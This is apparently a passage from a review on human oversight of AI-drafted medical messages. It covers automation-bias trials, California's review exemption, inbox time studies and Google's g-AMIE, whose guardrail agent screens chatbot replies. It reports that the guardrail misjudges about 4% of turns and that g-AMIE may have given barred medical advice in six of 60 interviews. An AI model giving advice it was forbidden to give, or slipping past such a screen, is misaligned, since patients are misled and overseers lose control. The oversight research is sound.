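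The influence of drafts on doctors has probably not faded in the same way, because doctors have less reason to change a better draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of live use in a Dutch hospital, found that doctors who kept more than a tenth of a draft sent about 86% of it. This might simply mean that they chose good drafts, since they were free to discard the rest.

### Trials that add a comparison

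*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later randomized trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, that compared doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who did not. The 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the doctors and left the suggestions unchanged for the rest. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

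The doctors given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These scores include three cases with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap would be larger still among doctors who read the suggestions.

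The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not how much of the gap between the groups was due to automation bias. The comparison group received correct suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect the help those doctors got. A third group with no suggestions would have separated the two effects.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, solved this problem by recording each doctor's initial answer. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that displays its sources, and could change their own.

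CORA's advice was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The published counts show what happened in those cases:

| Doctor's answer before seeing CORA's wrong answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, almost the same rate as in the MedStar experiment. In 44 of the 61 failures, the doctor had been wrong from the start, and in the other 17, CORA led the doctor to abandon a correct answer. If the MedStar doctors were similar, lack of knowledge may explain more of their misses than automation bias does. The comparison is rough, because the skin-disease questions were harder for the doctors who answered them than a misspelt drug name should be for a family doctor.

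When CORA was wrong and the doctor was initially right, doctors who thought a displayed source supported CORA's answer gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. Doctors who saw no such support did so in only 2 of 25. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have been persuaded first and then read the source generously. Still, a reviewer who only glances at the references is likely to approve a wrong answer if its source looks relevant.

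Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This demonstrates automation bias more clearly than the MedStar experiment, because the same people did well when the suggestion was right. However, the radiologists were assigning images a category score, and reviewing a paragraph of advice may be different.

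*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied from a chatbot's reports. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared the notes of specialists who received its report with those of colleagues who did not, and could not tell the two sets apart by diagnosis, tests, treatment or anything else they checked. These specialists questioned and examined each patient themselves, so they could compare the report with their own evidence. A doctor who answers a portal message has much less evidence. The trial also can't show what the specialists would have done with a report that contained a serious error.

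### Some errors are much easier to catch

A single detection rate hides large differences between kinds of error. In a randomized trial at a children's emergency department, which Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarizes, doctors reviewed 58 documents that a language model had drafted for patients going home. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record. But they corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly. ("MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or morphine sulphate.)

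The doctors had just treated these children, so a test or symptom that never occurred would have stood out. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical language and is only a few words long. The raters judged none of the errors left in the final medical records to be serious, which suggests that the doctors may have been better at noticing serious errors. The trial was too small to be sure.

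| Experiment | Errors presented | Share the reviewers got right |
|---|---|---|
| MedStar, replies to patients | 80 | about 33% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 92 | 34% |
| Discharge documents, unsupported statements | 22 | 82% |
| Discharge documents, wrong abbreviations | 22 | 27% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 12 per reader | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 12 per reader | 46% |

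The 80 errors in the MedStar row come from 20 doctors each reviewing the same four faulty drafts. Most of the detection rates in the table lie between a fifth and a half. It would be a mistake to apply them directly to CataractBot, whose surgeons rejected 9.8% of its actual answers to medical questions. If the surgeons caught only a third of the faulty answers, about 29% of the answers were faulty, which seems too high for advice drawn from the hospital's own documents about a routine operation. The surgeons probably noticed more, because they were specialists who answered the same few questions every week. They also rejected some answers purely as a matter of taste.

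### Does editing improve the draft?

Reviewers can miss many errors and still do more good than harm. The evidence is fairly consistent that doctors do better with a draft than without one. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the advice led doctors to correct 110 answers and change 23 from right to wrong, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The Indian eye surgeons also produced better answers when they edited GPT-4o's drafts than when they wrote from scratch.

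When experts review a chatbot's answers, the more relevant comparison is between the edited answer and the draft the patient would otherwise have received. The evidence on this comparison is mixed. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 21 questions about the retina in which GPT-4 drafts edited by specialists scored higher for quality than both the specialists' own answers and the answers of five chatbots. This directly supports expert editing, though the chatbots date from 2023 and had more errors to correct than newer ones.

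In other comparisons, the model did better alone than with doctors reviewing its output. Six emergency doctors at a South Korean hospital wrote discharge notes by hand and then edited a language model's drafts. JUCM reports that the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, above the handwritten notes (4.03) but below the unedited drafts (4.34). The doctors apparently deleted some useful information, as the eye surgeons did when they shortened their drafts. In the skin-disease experiment, CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted all its answers.

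Trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which doctors who used a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. One possible reason, it reported, is that people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most.

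Doctors thus accept some wrong advice and reject some good advice. As models improve, good advice becomes the usual case, and rejecting it does more harm in total. However, a reviewer who slightly worsens 20 routine replies and catches one missed ketoacidosis may save a child's life while lowering the average score. None of these studies weighed errors in a way that would settle whether that trade is worth it.

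### California's exemption for messages a doctor has read

California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since 1 January 2025, requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule does not cover messages about appointments and bills. A message is also exempt if it was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider", according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a notice in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, describes the review exemption in almost the same terms.

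The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) shows that the exemption was added by amendment. It also describes a more informative option the legislature considered, under which reviewed messages would carry a notice that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. The final act does not include that provision.

If the notice is meant to warn patients that a message may contain a machine's errors, the exemption makes sense only if a professional who reads the message will find them. The MedStar experiment contradicts this. In California, all 19 doctors who sent a faulty reply could have sent it without a notice, including those who changed nothing, as long as they had read the draft. The act does not define "reviewed", set a minimum review time or require a record of what the reviewer checked.

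A better argument for the exemption is about responsibility. A doctor who signs a letter that a secretary drafted is responsible for its contents, and patients don't expect to be told who typed it. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have somebody read each message. They would probably rather avoid the notice, because patients like AI-written replies slightly less when they know about the AI, according to a survey of 1,455 people that Hu and colleagues describe. But hospitals get the exemption whether the reader checks the message carefully or only glances at it.

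The notice from the 2024 draft seems better. It would tell patients truthfully how the message was written, and it might make the parent of a vomiting child a little quicker to phone if the child got worse. The only downside for a hospital might be slightly lower patient satisfaction.

California's lawmakers have since shown more doubt about review. In 2026 the state adopted AB 1979, which is meant to ensure that clinicians can still use their own judgement when software informs their decisions. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Bonta, as saying that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

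A companion bill, AB 2575, dealt with who is to blame when a clinician misses the software's error. It would have stopped companies and hospitals from arguing that they were no longer liable because a clinician had failed to override the AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). It would also have barred employers from punishing staff solely for overriding the software or relying on it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, joined hospitals and insurers in opposing the bill as too broad. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

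Without that rule, a developer can still argue that the reviewing doctor should have caught the mistake, although the experiments suggest that most doctors would have missed it too. Doctors who disagree with AI may also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). A reviewer who is unsure about a draft therefore has a legal reason to leave it unchanged.

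## AI-drafted replies in hospital inboxes: what review costs in time

Doctors in several large American health systems now review AI-drafted replies to their own patients, a task the MedStar experiment simulated. Checking answers was an extra job for CataractBot's surgeons, but these doctors have to answer their patients' messages anyway, so a draft is worth having if reviewing it takes less time or effort than writing a reply.

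### How a draft reaches the doctor

Hu and colleagues found seven studies of live use, published up to early 2025. All seven tested the same kind of tool, which ran on GPT-4 inside Epic's record system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how it worked at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands:

1. A patient writes to the doctor through the hospital's portal.
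2. A smaller model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts the message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork.
3. GPT-4 receives the message, instructions for that category and selected details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. It writes a draft.
4. The doctor sees the message and the draft together, and chooses to start with the draft or with a blank reply.
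5. The doctor edits the text and sends it. The Groningen version has no button for sending a draft straight away.

The draft usually appears before the doctor opens the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software took an average of 55 seconds to produce a draft on one day at the University of California San Diego. If it took longer than four minutes, the doctor got the message without a draft.

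Patients see nothing until a clinician presses "send", so *r* is 100% in the formula *e*(1 − *r* · *d*). The number of faulty replies then depends on how many drafts are faulty and how many of the faults clinicians notice. How many they notice depends partly on how long they spend reading.

### A load that was already growing

Patients' messages to their doctors increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). That is about 20% a year. Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to have added to doctors' existing work rather than replaced it. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, reported in 2024 that its doctors' daily messages had been growing by more than 30% a year.

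The Groningen article cites earlier research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes in the inbox, 37% of it outside working hours. Hospitals hope to reduce this time.

### What happened in live use

The live studies found small time savings or none, but they used different comparisons. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also followed 70 colleagues who got none. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the same Stanford clinicians before and after they started getting drafts.

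The Groningen team and a larger NYU study, described in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, both compared replies that clinicians started from a draft with replies they started from scratch. This comparison can overstate the time drafts save. If clinicians use drafts mostly for easy messages, those replies will be quicker whether or not the draft helped.

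| Study | Size | Drafts used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2023 | 122 physicians, 10,679 replies | – | Reading 21.8% longer, no significant change in replying |
| Garcia and colleagues, 2023 | 162 clinicians, five weeks | 20% | No significant change |
| NYU Tandon, 2023–24 | more than 55,000 messages | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen, 2024 | 100 clinicians, 919 replies | 58% | Median of 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without |

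The Groningen row gives the time for replies in which the clinician kept at least a tenth of the draft. Times cannot be compared across rows, because the hospitals started and stopped timing at different points.

Groningen's 58% uptake, far higher than the figures from elsewhere, counts all 529 replies for which a clinician clicked on the draft. In 302 of those, the clinician kept less than a tenth of the text. Clinicians kept at least a tenth in the other 227, or 25% of all 919 replies, which is close to the American figures. They also had little practice, since 100 clinicians sent only about nine replies each over 16 weeks.

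Clinicians rarely send a draft unedited. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025, also describes a near-universal need for edits.

### Where the saved seconds go

Drafts make the writing faster and the reading slower. In Groningen, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds on the text, compared with 88 seconds for a blank reply. But they had first spent 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started blank. The 14 seconds they gained in writing were smaller than the 19 they lost in reading. (The total still came out slightly lower, because medians don't add up exactly.)

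Tai-Seale and colleagues found the same pattern. Reading time rose 21.8% and reply time fell 5.9%, but the changes were similar in seconds because doctors spent much less time reading than replying. In the group that got drafts first, the medians beforehand were 26 seconds for reading and 70 for replying, so drafts would have added about six seconds and saved about four. The saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The replies also grew 17.9% longer, so the physicians sent more text for roughly the same work.

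Unused drafts take time too. According to NYU Tandon, time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the 7% gain. As a rough calculation, if clinicians save 24 seconds on each of the 19.4% of replies for which they use the draft, losing just under six seconds on each of the others would cancel the whole gain. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 23 words.

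If the number of messages keeps growing by 20% a year, the added work would cancel out even a 7% time saving on every message in less than five months.

The savings also depend on who is answering. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, describes a longer pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and responded 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three. Support staff probably get more simple factual questions, such as how to book an appointment, and someone who knows the answer can check the draft at a glance.

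### Counting the sentences a doctor would change

Timing how long clinicians take to review AI drafts requires a hospital that already uses them. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth College study, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the work without such a hospital. They compared an AI draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message and counted the changes needed to turn the draft into the clinician's reply.

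Their measure, called edit-F1, sorts the sentences into three groups. *K* is the number of sentences in the draft that match something in the clinician's reply, *D* the number the clinician would delete, and *A* the number the clinician would add. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician can keep, *K*/(*K* + *D*). Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, *K*/(*K* + *A*). Edit-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

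edit-F1 = 2*K* / (2*K* + *D* + *A*).

In a message exchange that Tai-Seale and colleagues published, a patient wrote that their knee had got better and their elbow hurt. GPT-4's draft reply had six sentences, not counting the greeting and sign-off. It included a sentence welcoming the news about the knee, a suggestion that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, and directions for finding test results. The physician kept only the sentence about the knee. She added that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that she would rather examine it first.

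That makes one sentence kept, five deleted and two added. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1/3, and edit-F1 is 2/(2 + 5 + 2), or 22%.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing. In the example, a physician who deleted all six draft sentences and wrote three of her own would make nine changes. Using the draft takes seven, which is 22% fewer. But she could also click on the blank reply and write her three sentences without deleting anything. Compared with that, using the draft meant she had one less sentence to write, a friendly line about a knee, but she had to read six sentences and delete five.

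Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in the study, scoring 26% when its instructions explained what clinicians' replies usually contain. Its precision was 20% and its recall was 43%. At these averages, a clinician sending a five-sentence reply would keep about two sentences from the draft, delete eight or nine, and write three.

### How large the study was

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents the work as an analysis of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The conversations are real, but the team used about 144,000 of them to train small models. The scores come from test sets of 100 to 300 messages, and the hospital did not allow the models to answer live messages. Gemini's 26% comes from 100 partly artificial messages because the team could not send real ones to a commercial model. On 300 real messages with replies from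 paid clinicians, the small models averaged 14% at best.

A good draft can still get a low score. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 24%. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in different ways, and by this measure the best model's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. A model could hardly do much better without learning the particular doctor's habits.

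The study is more informative about what the drafts lack. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. The small models, without special training or instructions, did so in 2% and 5%, but proposed treatment in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% for clinicians. In one case that Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

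That edit replaces one sentence with another, so edit-F1 counts it as two changes, the same as swapping one pleasantry for another. But the edit matters far more to the patient, and the physician could make it only by thinking about the message independently of the draft.

### Why expected editing is not measured time

Edit-F1 counts deleting a sentence and writing one as equal work, although deleting takes a second or two and writing takes perhaps 20 seconds. It also leaves out the time a clinician spends reading the draft and looking things up in the record, so a draft with a decent score can still waste time.

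The score may also overstate how much clinicians edit. It is based on the assumption that they change the draft until it contains what they would have written themselves. In practice they keep sentences that seem good enough. The Boston oncologists' edited replies, for example, were almost as long as GPT-4's drafts. The score can therefore underestimate the work of a careful clinician, who reads and looks up a great deal, and overestimate the work of one who accepts most of the draft.

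Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only once physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. The best scores in his study fall far short of that. He also said that better-adapted models could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, which is more than the total of 50 minutes that clinicians spent in the inbox in research cited by the Groningen team. The Dartmouth team plans to measure actual editing time next.

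### Less effort but no less time

The Stanford clinicians felt less burdened and less exhausted by work, even though the logs showed no time saved. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. The average time per reply rose by about 12 seconds, a change that could easily be due to chance.

These results are compatible because drafts can reduce effort without saving time. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less taxing than writing. A tired doctor may find it easier to adjust a draft than to start from scratch, even if both take two and a half minutes. Hu and colleagues report that in another pilot, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce mental load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

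Clinicians may also misjudge how much time the drafts save, because a draft that saves a minute of typing is easier to remember than a few seconds lost on each of four unwanted drafts. This would help explain why some clinicians in the pilots reported saving time when the logs showed no saving.

The evidence that drafts relieve clinicians is weaker than the size of the change suggests, though. The average Stanford clinician used 8.6 drafts in five weeks, fewer than two a week. So few drafts seem unlikely to have cut the load by almost a quarter. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and those who liked the drafts may have been more willing to answer the second one. The study also had no comparison group without drafts, so a quieter month or enthusiasm for a new tool could have produced part of the improvement.

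Some physicians in San Diego valued the drafts as a starting point or liked their warm tone, while others found them "overly nice" or thought they recommended appointments too often. The drafts probably do bring relief to some clinicians. A randomized study that asked clinicians with and without drafts about their workload would show how much.

### Results from 2026

Live results from 2026 do not show a clear improvement. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarizes a retrospective study in which clinicians replied faster when they used a draft but did no less work after hours. Adopting the tool was also associated with a longer time between the patient's message and the reply. Clinicians probably used drafts for the easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The extra reading may also have slowed down everything else.

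*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which physicians spent longest on a message when they changed its clinical interpretation. Scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Software with access to the hospital's calendar could probably eliminate many of these, but hospitals need a doctor for the clinical edits.

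Newer models write drafts that look easier to edit. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, clinicians rated perceived editing effort on a four-point scale, where lower means less effort. Epic's drafts scored 2.38, those from a system built on GPT-4.1 scored 1.46, and those from one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.41. Nobody timed the editing, though, and the Stanford pilot is a reason not to infer time savings from ratings of effort. No published study appears to have timed clinicians using drafts from a model as recent as GPT-5 in live practice.

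Better drafts may not help equally with all messages. In NYU Stern's *New Research Reveals Uptake of AI-powered Messaging in Healthcare Settings*, Batia Wiesenfeld, one of the NYU researchers, said that generative AI tends to make easy tasks easier but hard tasks "much more difficult". The doctor already knows the short answer that an easy message needs, but has to work out the answer to a hard one and then also find where a fluent draft differs from it.

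### Saving time by reading less

To review a draft safely, a doctor has to read the patient's message, check the record where necessary and decide what the patient needs. These steps are also most of the work of writing a reply, so a draft can safely save only the time spent typing.

The Groningen figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a draft can save. Replies that clinicians wrote from scratch had a median of 34 words, which take about 50 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. The drafts they kept had a median of 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read. A draft that needed no changes would therefore save just under 40 of the 157 seconds, or about a quarter. The saving would be larger for slow typists and long replies. But if drafts halved the time a hospital's doctors spent on ordinary messages, the doctors would almost certainly be reading or thinking less than before.

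Physicians already seem to read drafts quickly. Two of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues published have 103 and 160 words, which take 26 and 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Yet reading time rose by only about six seconds per message. Some messages had no draft, and physicians may have read some drafts after clicking "Start with Draft", when the log was already counting reply time. Still, they probably skimmed or skipped many drafts. This is dangerous when a doctor sends a draft after only skimming it, though not when the doctor skips the draft and writes the reply.

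A quick reader could miss the one sentence that needed changing in the friendly 160-word draft. A patient had mentioned that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a weight-loss medicine. Among pleasantries about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, the draft said that the doctor could write a new prescription for that dose, though it recommended an appointment first. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about side effects.

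Wang and Wang point out that a low rate of editing in hospital logs may mean either that the AI drafts were good or that the review was careless. They describe a study from a Japanese hospital in which AI drafts cut the median time for a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. When the hospital checked 11 of the summaries for safety, nine contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify. Therapists would need to use some of the 13 minutes saved to keep such errors out of the record.

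None of the live inbox studies in the table counted the errors in the replies that clinicians sent. The Groningen article concludes that its results imply safe use, but it measured word counts and time. Doctors in the MedStar experiment, which did count errors, missed two thirds of them. Nobody has yet measured both time and errors in the same inbox, so it is unknown how much extra reading time it takes to catch one more error.

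To see why busy doctors may decide that the extra reading isn't worth it, suppose that a quick look catches a third of faulty drafts and another minute per draft raises this to two thirds.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Extra reading time per additional fault caught |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 hours |
| 0.2% | 25 hours |

At a 2% error rate, a doctor who handles 20 messages a day would spend an extra 20 minutes a day reading carefully and catch one more fault every seven or eight working days. That may well be worthwhile if the fault is a missed blood clot, but probably not if it is a wrong phone number. If the model made a tenth as many errors, the doctor would have to read carefully for about 15 weeks to catch each additional fault. The doctor would then have even less reason to keep reading closely, particularly if the hospital had introduced the drafts to save time.

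## Google's g-AMIE: a chatbot that leaves all advice to a doctor

In a hospital inbox, AI drafts a reply to a single message, but the doctor often needs to ask the patient something before giving advice. Google's research system g-AMIE first interviews the patient by text chat, without giving any personal medical advice, and then writes a clinical note and a draft message. A doctor later edits both and decides whether to send the message to the patient.

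In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE", and test it in staged consultations. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an earlier Google chatbot that told patients what might be wrong with them.

### How the software withholds advice

Vedadi and colleagues count two things as individual medical advice. One is a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results. The other is a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a change in lifestyle. The chatbot may give neither. A consultation runs as follows:

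1. A program called the dialogue agent asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what the patient has written, which guides the next question.
2. When it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions that help to tell those diagnoses apart. The patient doesn't see the list.
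3. It summarizes the conversation, asks the patient to correct mistakes and raise any other concerns, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
4. Another program writes the note and the draft message.
5. The overseeing doctor reviews everything, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The dialogue agent has instructions not to give advice, but a model trained to be helpful may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. A separate program, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The limit keeps the chat from stalling, but some advice could presumably still get through after the third attempt.

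To test the guardrail agent, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE chats. They agreed 80% of the time, which shows that the line between advice and information is blurred. The team used the labels of the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail agent matched those labels in 96% of turns. With about 13 turns per chat, a 4% error rate per turn would put a misjudged reply in roughly four chats in ten, though some of these would be harmless replies flagged by mistake. The team had also tuned the agent's instructions on the same chats, so the agent may do worse on new ones.

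### The clinician cockpit

The doctor reviews each case in a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. Ten outpatient doctors helped to design it in one-hour sessions, which included 20 minutes for designing their own ideal version. All of them wanted a SOAP note, a format that doctors learn in training:

- Subjective: what the patient reports.
- Objective: measurements, examination findings and test results.
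- Assessment: the likely diagnoses, with reasons.
- Plan: tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

The cockpit shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Doctors can edit everything except the transcript.

The software writes the first two parts of the note from the transcript, uses them to work out the diagnoses and the plan, and writes the patient's message last. An early omission can therefore affect everything that follows. In one test case, the software left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of the note and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor can catch such an omission in the cockpit, but only by reading the conversation as well as the summary.

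### Sixty staged consultations

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each with a known diagnosis. They went through every scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. In the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision. The 20 doctors and 20 other clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE, and wrote their own notes and messages.

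Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. They did not know whether a person or a program had done the interview, and the researchers asked them to work as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen more doctors then rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
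| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated good | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

For the diagnosis row, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model g-AMIE runs on, checked the diagnoses against the known answers. But doctors also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest.

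g-AMIE may have broken the ban in six of the 60 interviews. One borderline reply told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be useful, "but for now, that's fine". The patient could easily take this to mean that the blood pressure was fine. When another patient asked whether her stomach trouble could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. Some of the doctors found the ban harder to follow. One ended a consultation about epilepsy medicine in pregnancy by ordering blood tests and telling the patient that it was important to adjust the dose.

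The ban seems to work well, but even with no definite breach in 60 interviews, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Only one person judged each interview, and the medical students' disagreements suggest that another judge might have set a different threshold for a breach.

g-AMIE also asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the human groups. A good clinician would not ask about all of them in every case. But if nobody asks about a symptom that matters, it won't appear in the transcript, and the overseer has to notice that the question is missing.

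### An unfamiliar task for the human groups

The table does not reliably rank software against clinicians, because the doctors had no specific training for the task. Doctors learn to connect the questions they ask with a diagnosis, which they normally discuss with the patient. Here they had to conduct a typed interview, keep their conclusions to themselves and write a note for a stranger. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on most measures. They had more years of practice on average, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest they may also have been more used to this kind of restricted interview.

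The actors followed written cases, so they could not change their minds, forget a medicine or turn up with a problem nobody had planned for. Everything took place by text, which suits a chatbot. The clinicians also had no AI help with their notes, although a hospital that could use g-AMIE could instead give its staff a note-writing program. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

For expert review, the more useful comparison is between g-AMIE's drafts before and after a doctor edited them.

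### What the overseers' edits changed

The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would happen about one time in 20. The split may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with and had more room to get worse. The overseers improved 20% of the doctors' diagnoses and 16.7% of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

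Overseers' edits to the treatment plans tended to make the recommended tests less appropriate and the follow-up arrangements more appropriate. Overseers often added advice to seek more urgent care, which drafts from both people and software sometimes lacked when the patient needed it. According to Vedadi and colleagues' reading of the edits, overseers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. Many other edits only shortened the note, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis.

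The independent doctors considered the overseer's final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% there was not enough information. For the woman who asked about cancer but had a stomach ulcer, the overseer added safety information to g-AMIE's message. The plan still did not name the acid-reducing drug and its dose, or a test for the bacterium that causes many ulcers. The plans from both human groups included these after review.

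The 43.3% is not comparable to the two thirds of errors that doctors missed in the MedStar experiment, because researchers had planted those errors. An inappropriate g-AMIE edit could be a missed error, a needless change or a difference of opinion. The overseers didn't know whether they were writing for an emergency department or a family practice, and some edited with billing in mind. A rater who imagined a different setting could easily disagree with them.

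Even so, the raters judged the overall quality poor or worse in 12 of the 60 cases, all of which a doctor had reviewed. Vedadi and colleagues expect doctors with training and experience in the task to do better, which is plausible. But these overseers also had no other patients waiting, and doctors who review cases between appointments may do worse.

### Time and mental effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time doctors needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. If this held in practice, the same doctors could handle two thirds more patients. But overseers asked for a follow-up consultation with a doctor in 6.7% of cases. If each of these takes as long as a full consultation, the time saved falls from 40% to about a third.

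The comparison also uses two separate studies with different doctors. Text consultations are slow because the doctor has to type and then wait for each reply. Vedadi and colleagues did not compare the review with an ordinary visit or phone call, so a normal clinic could save much less time.

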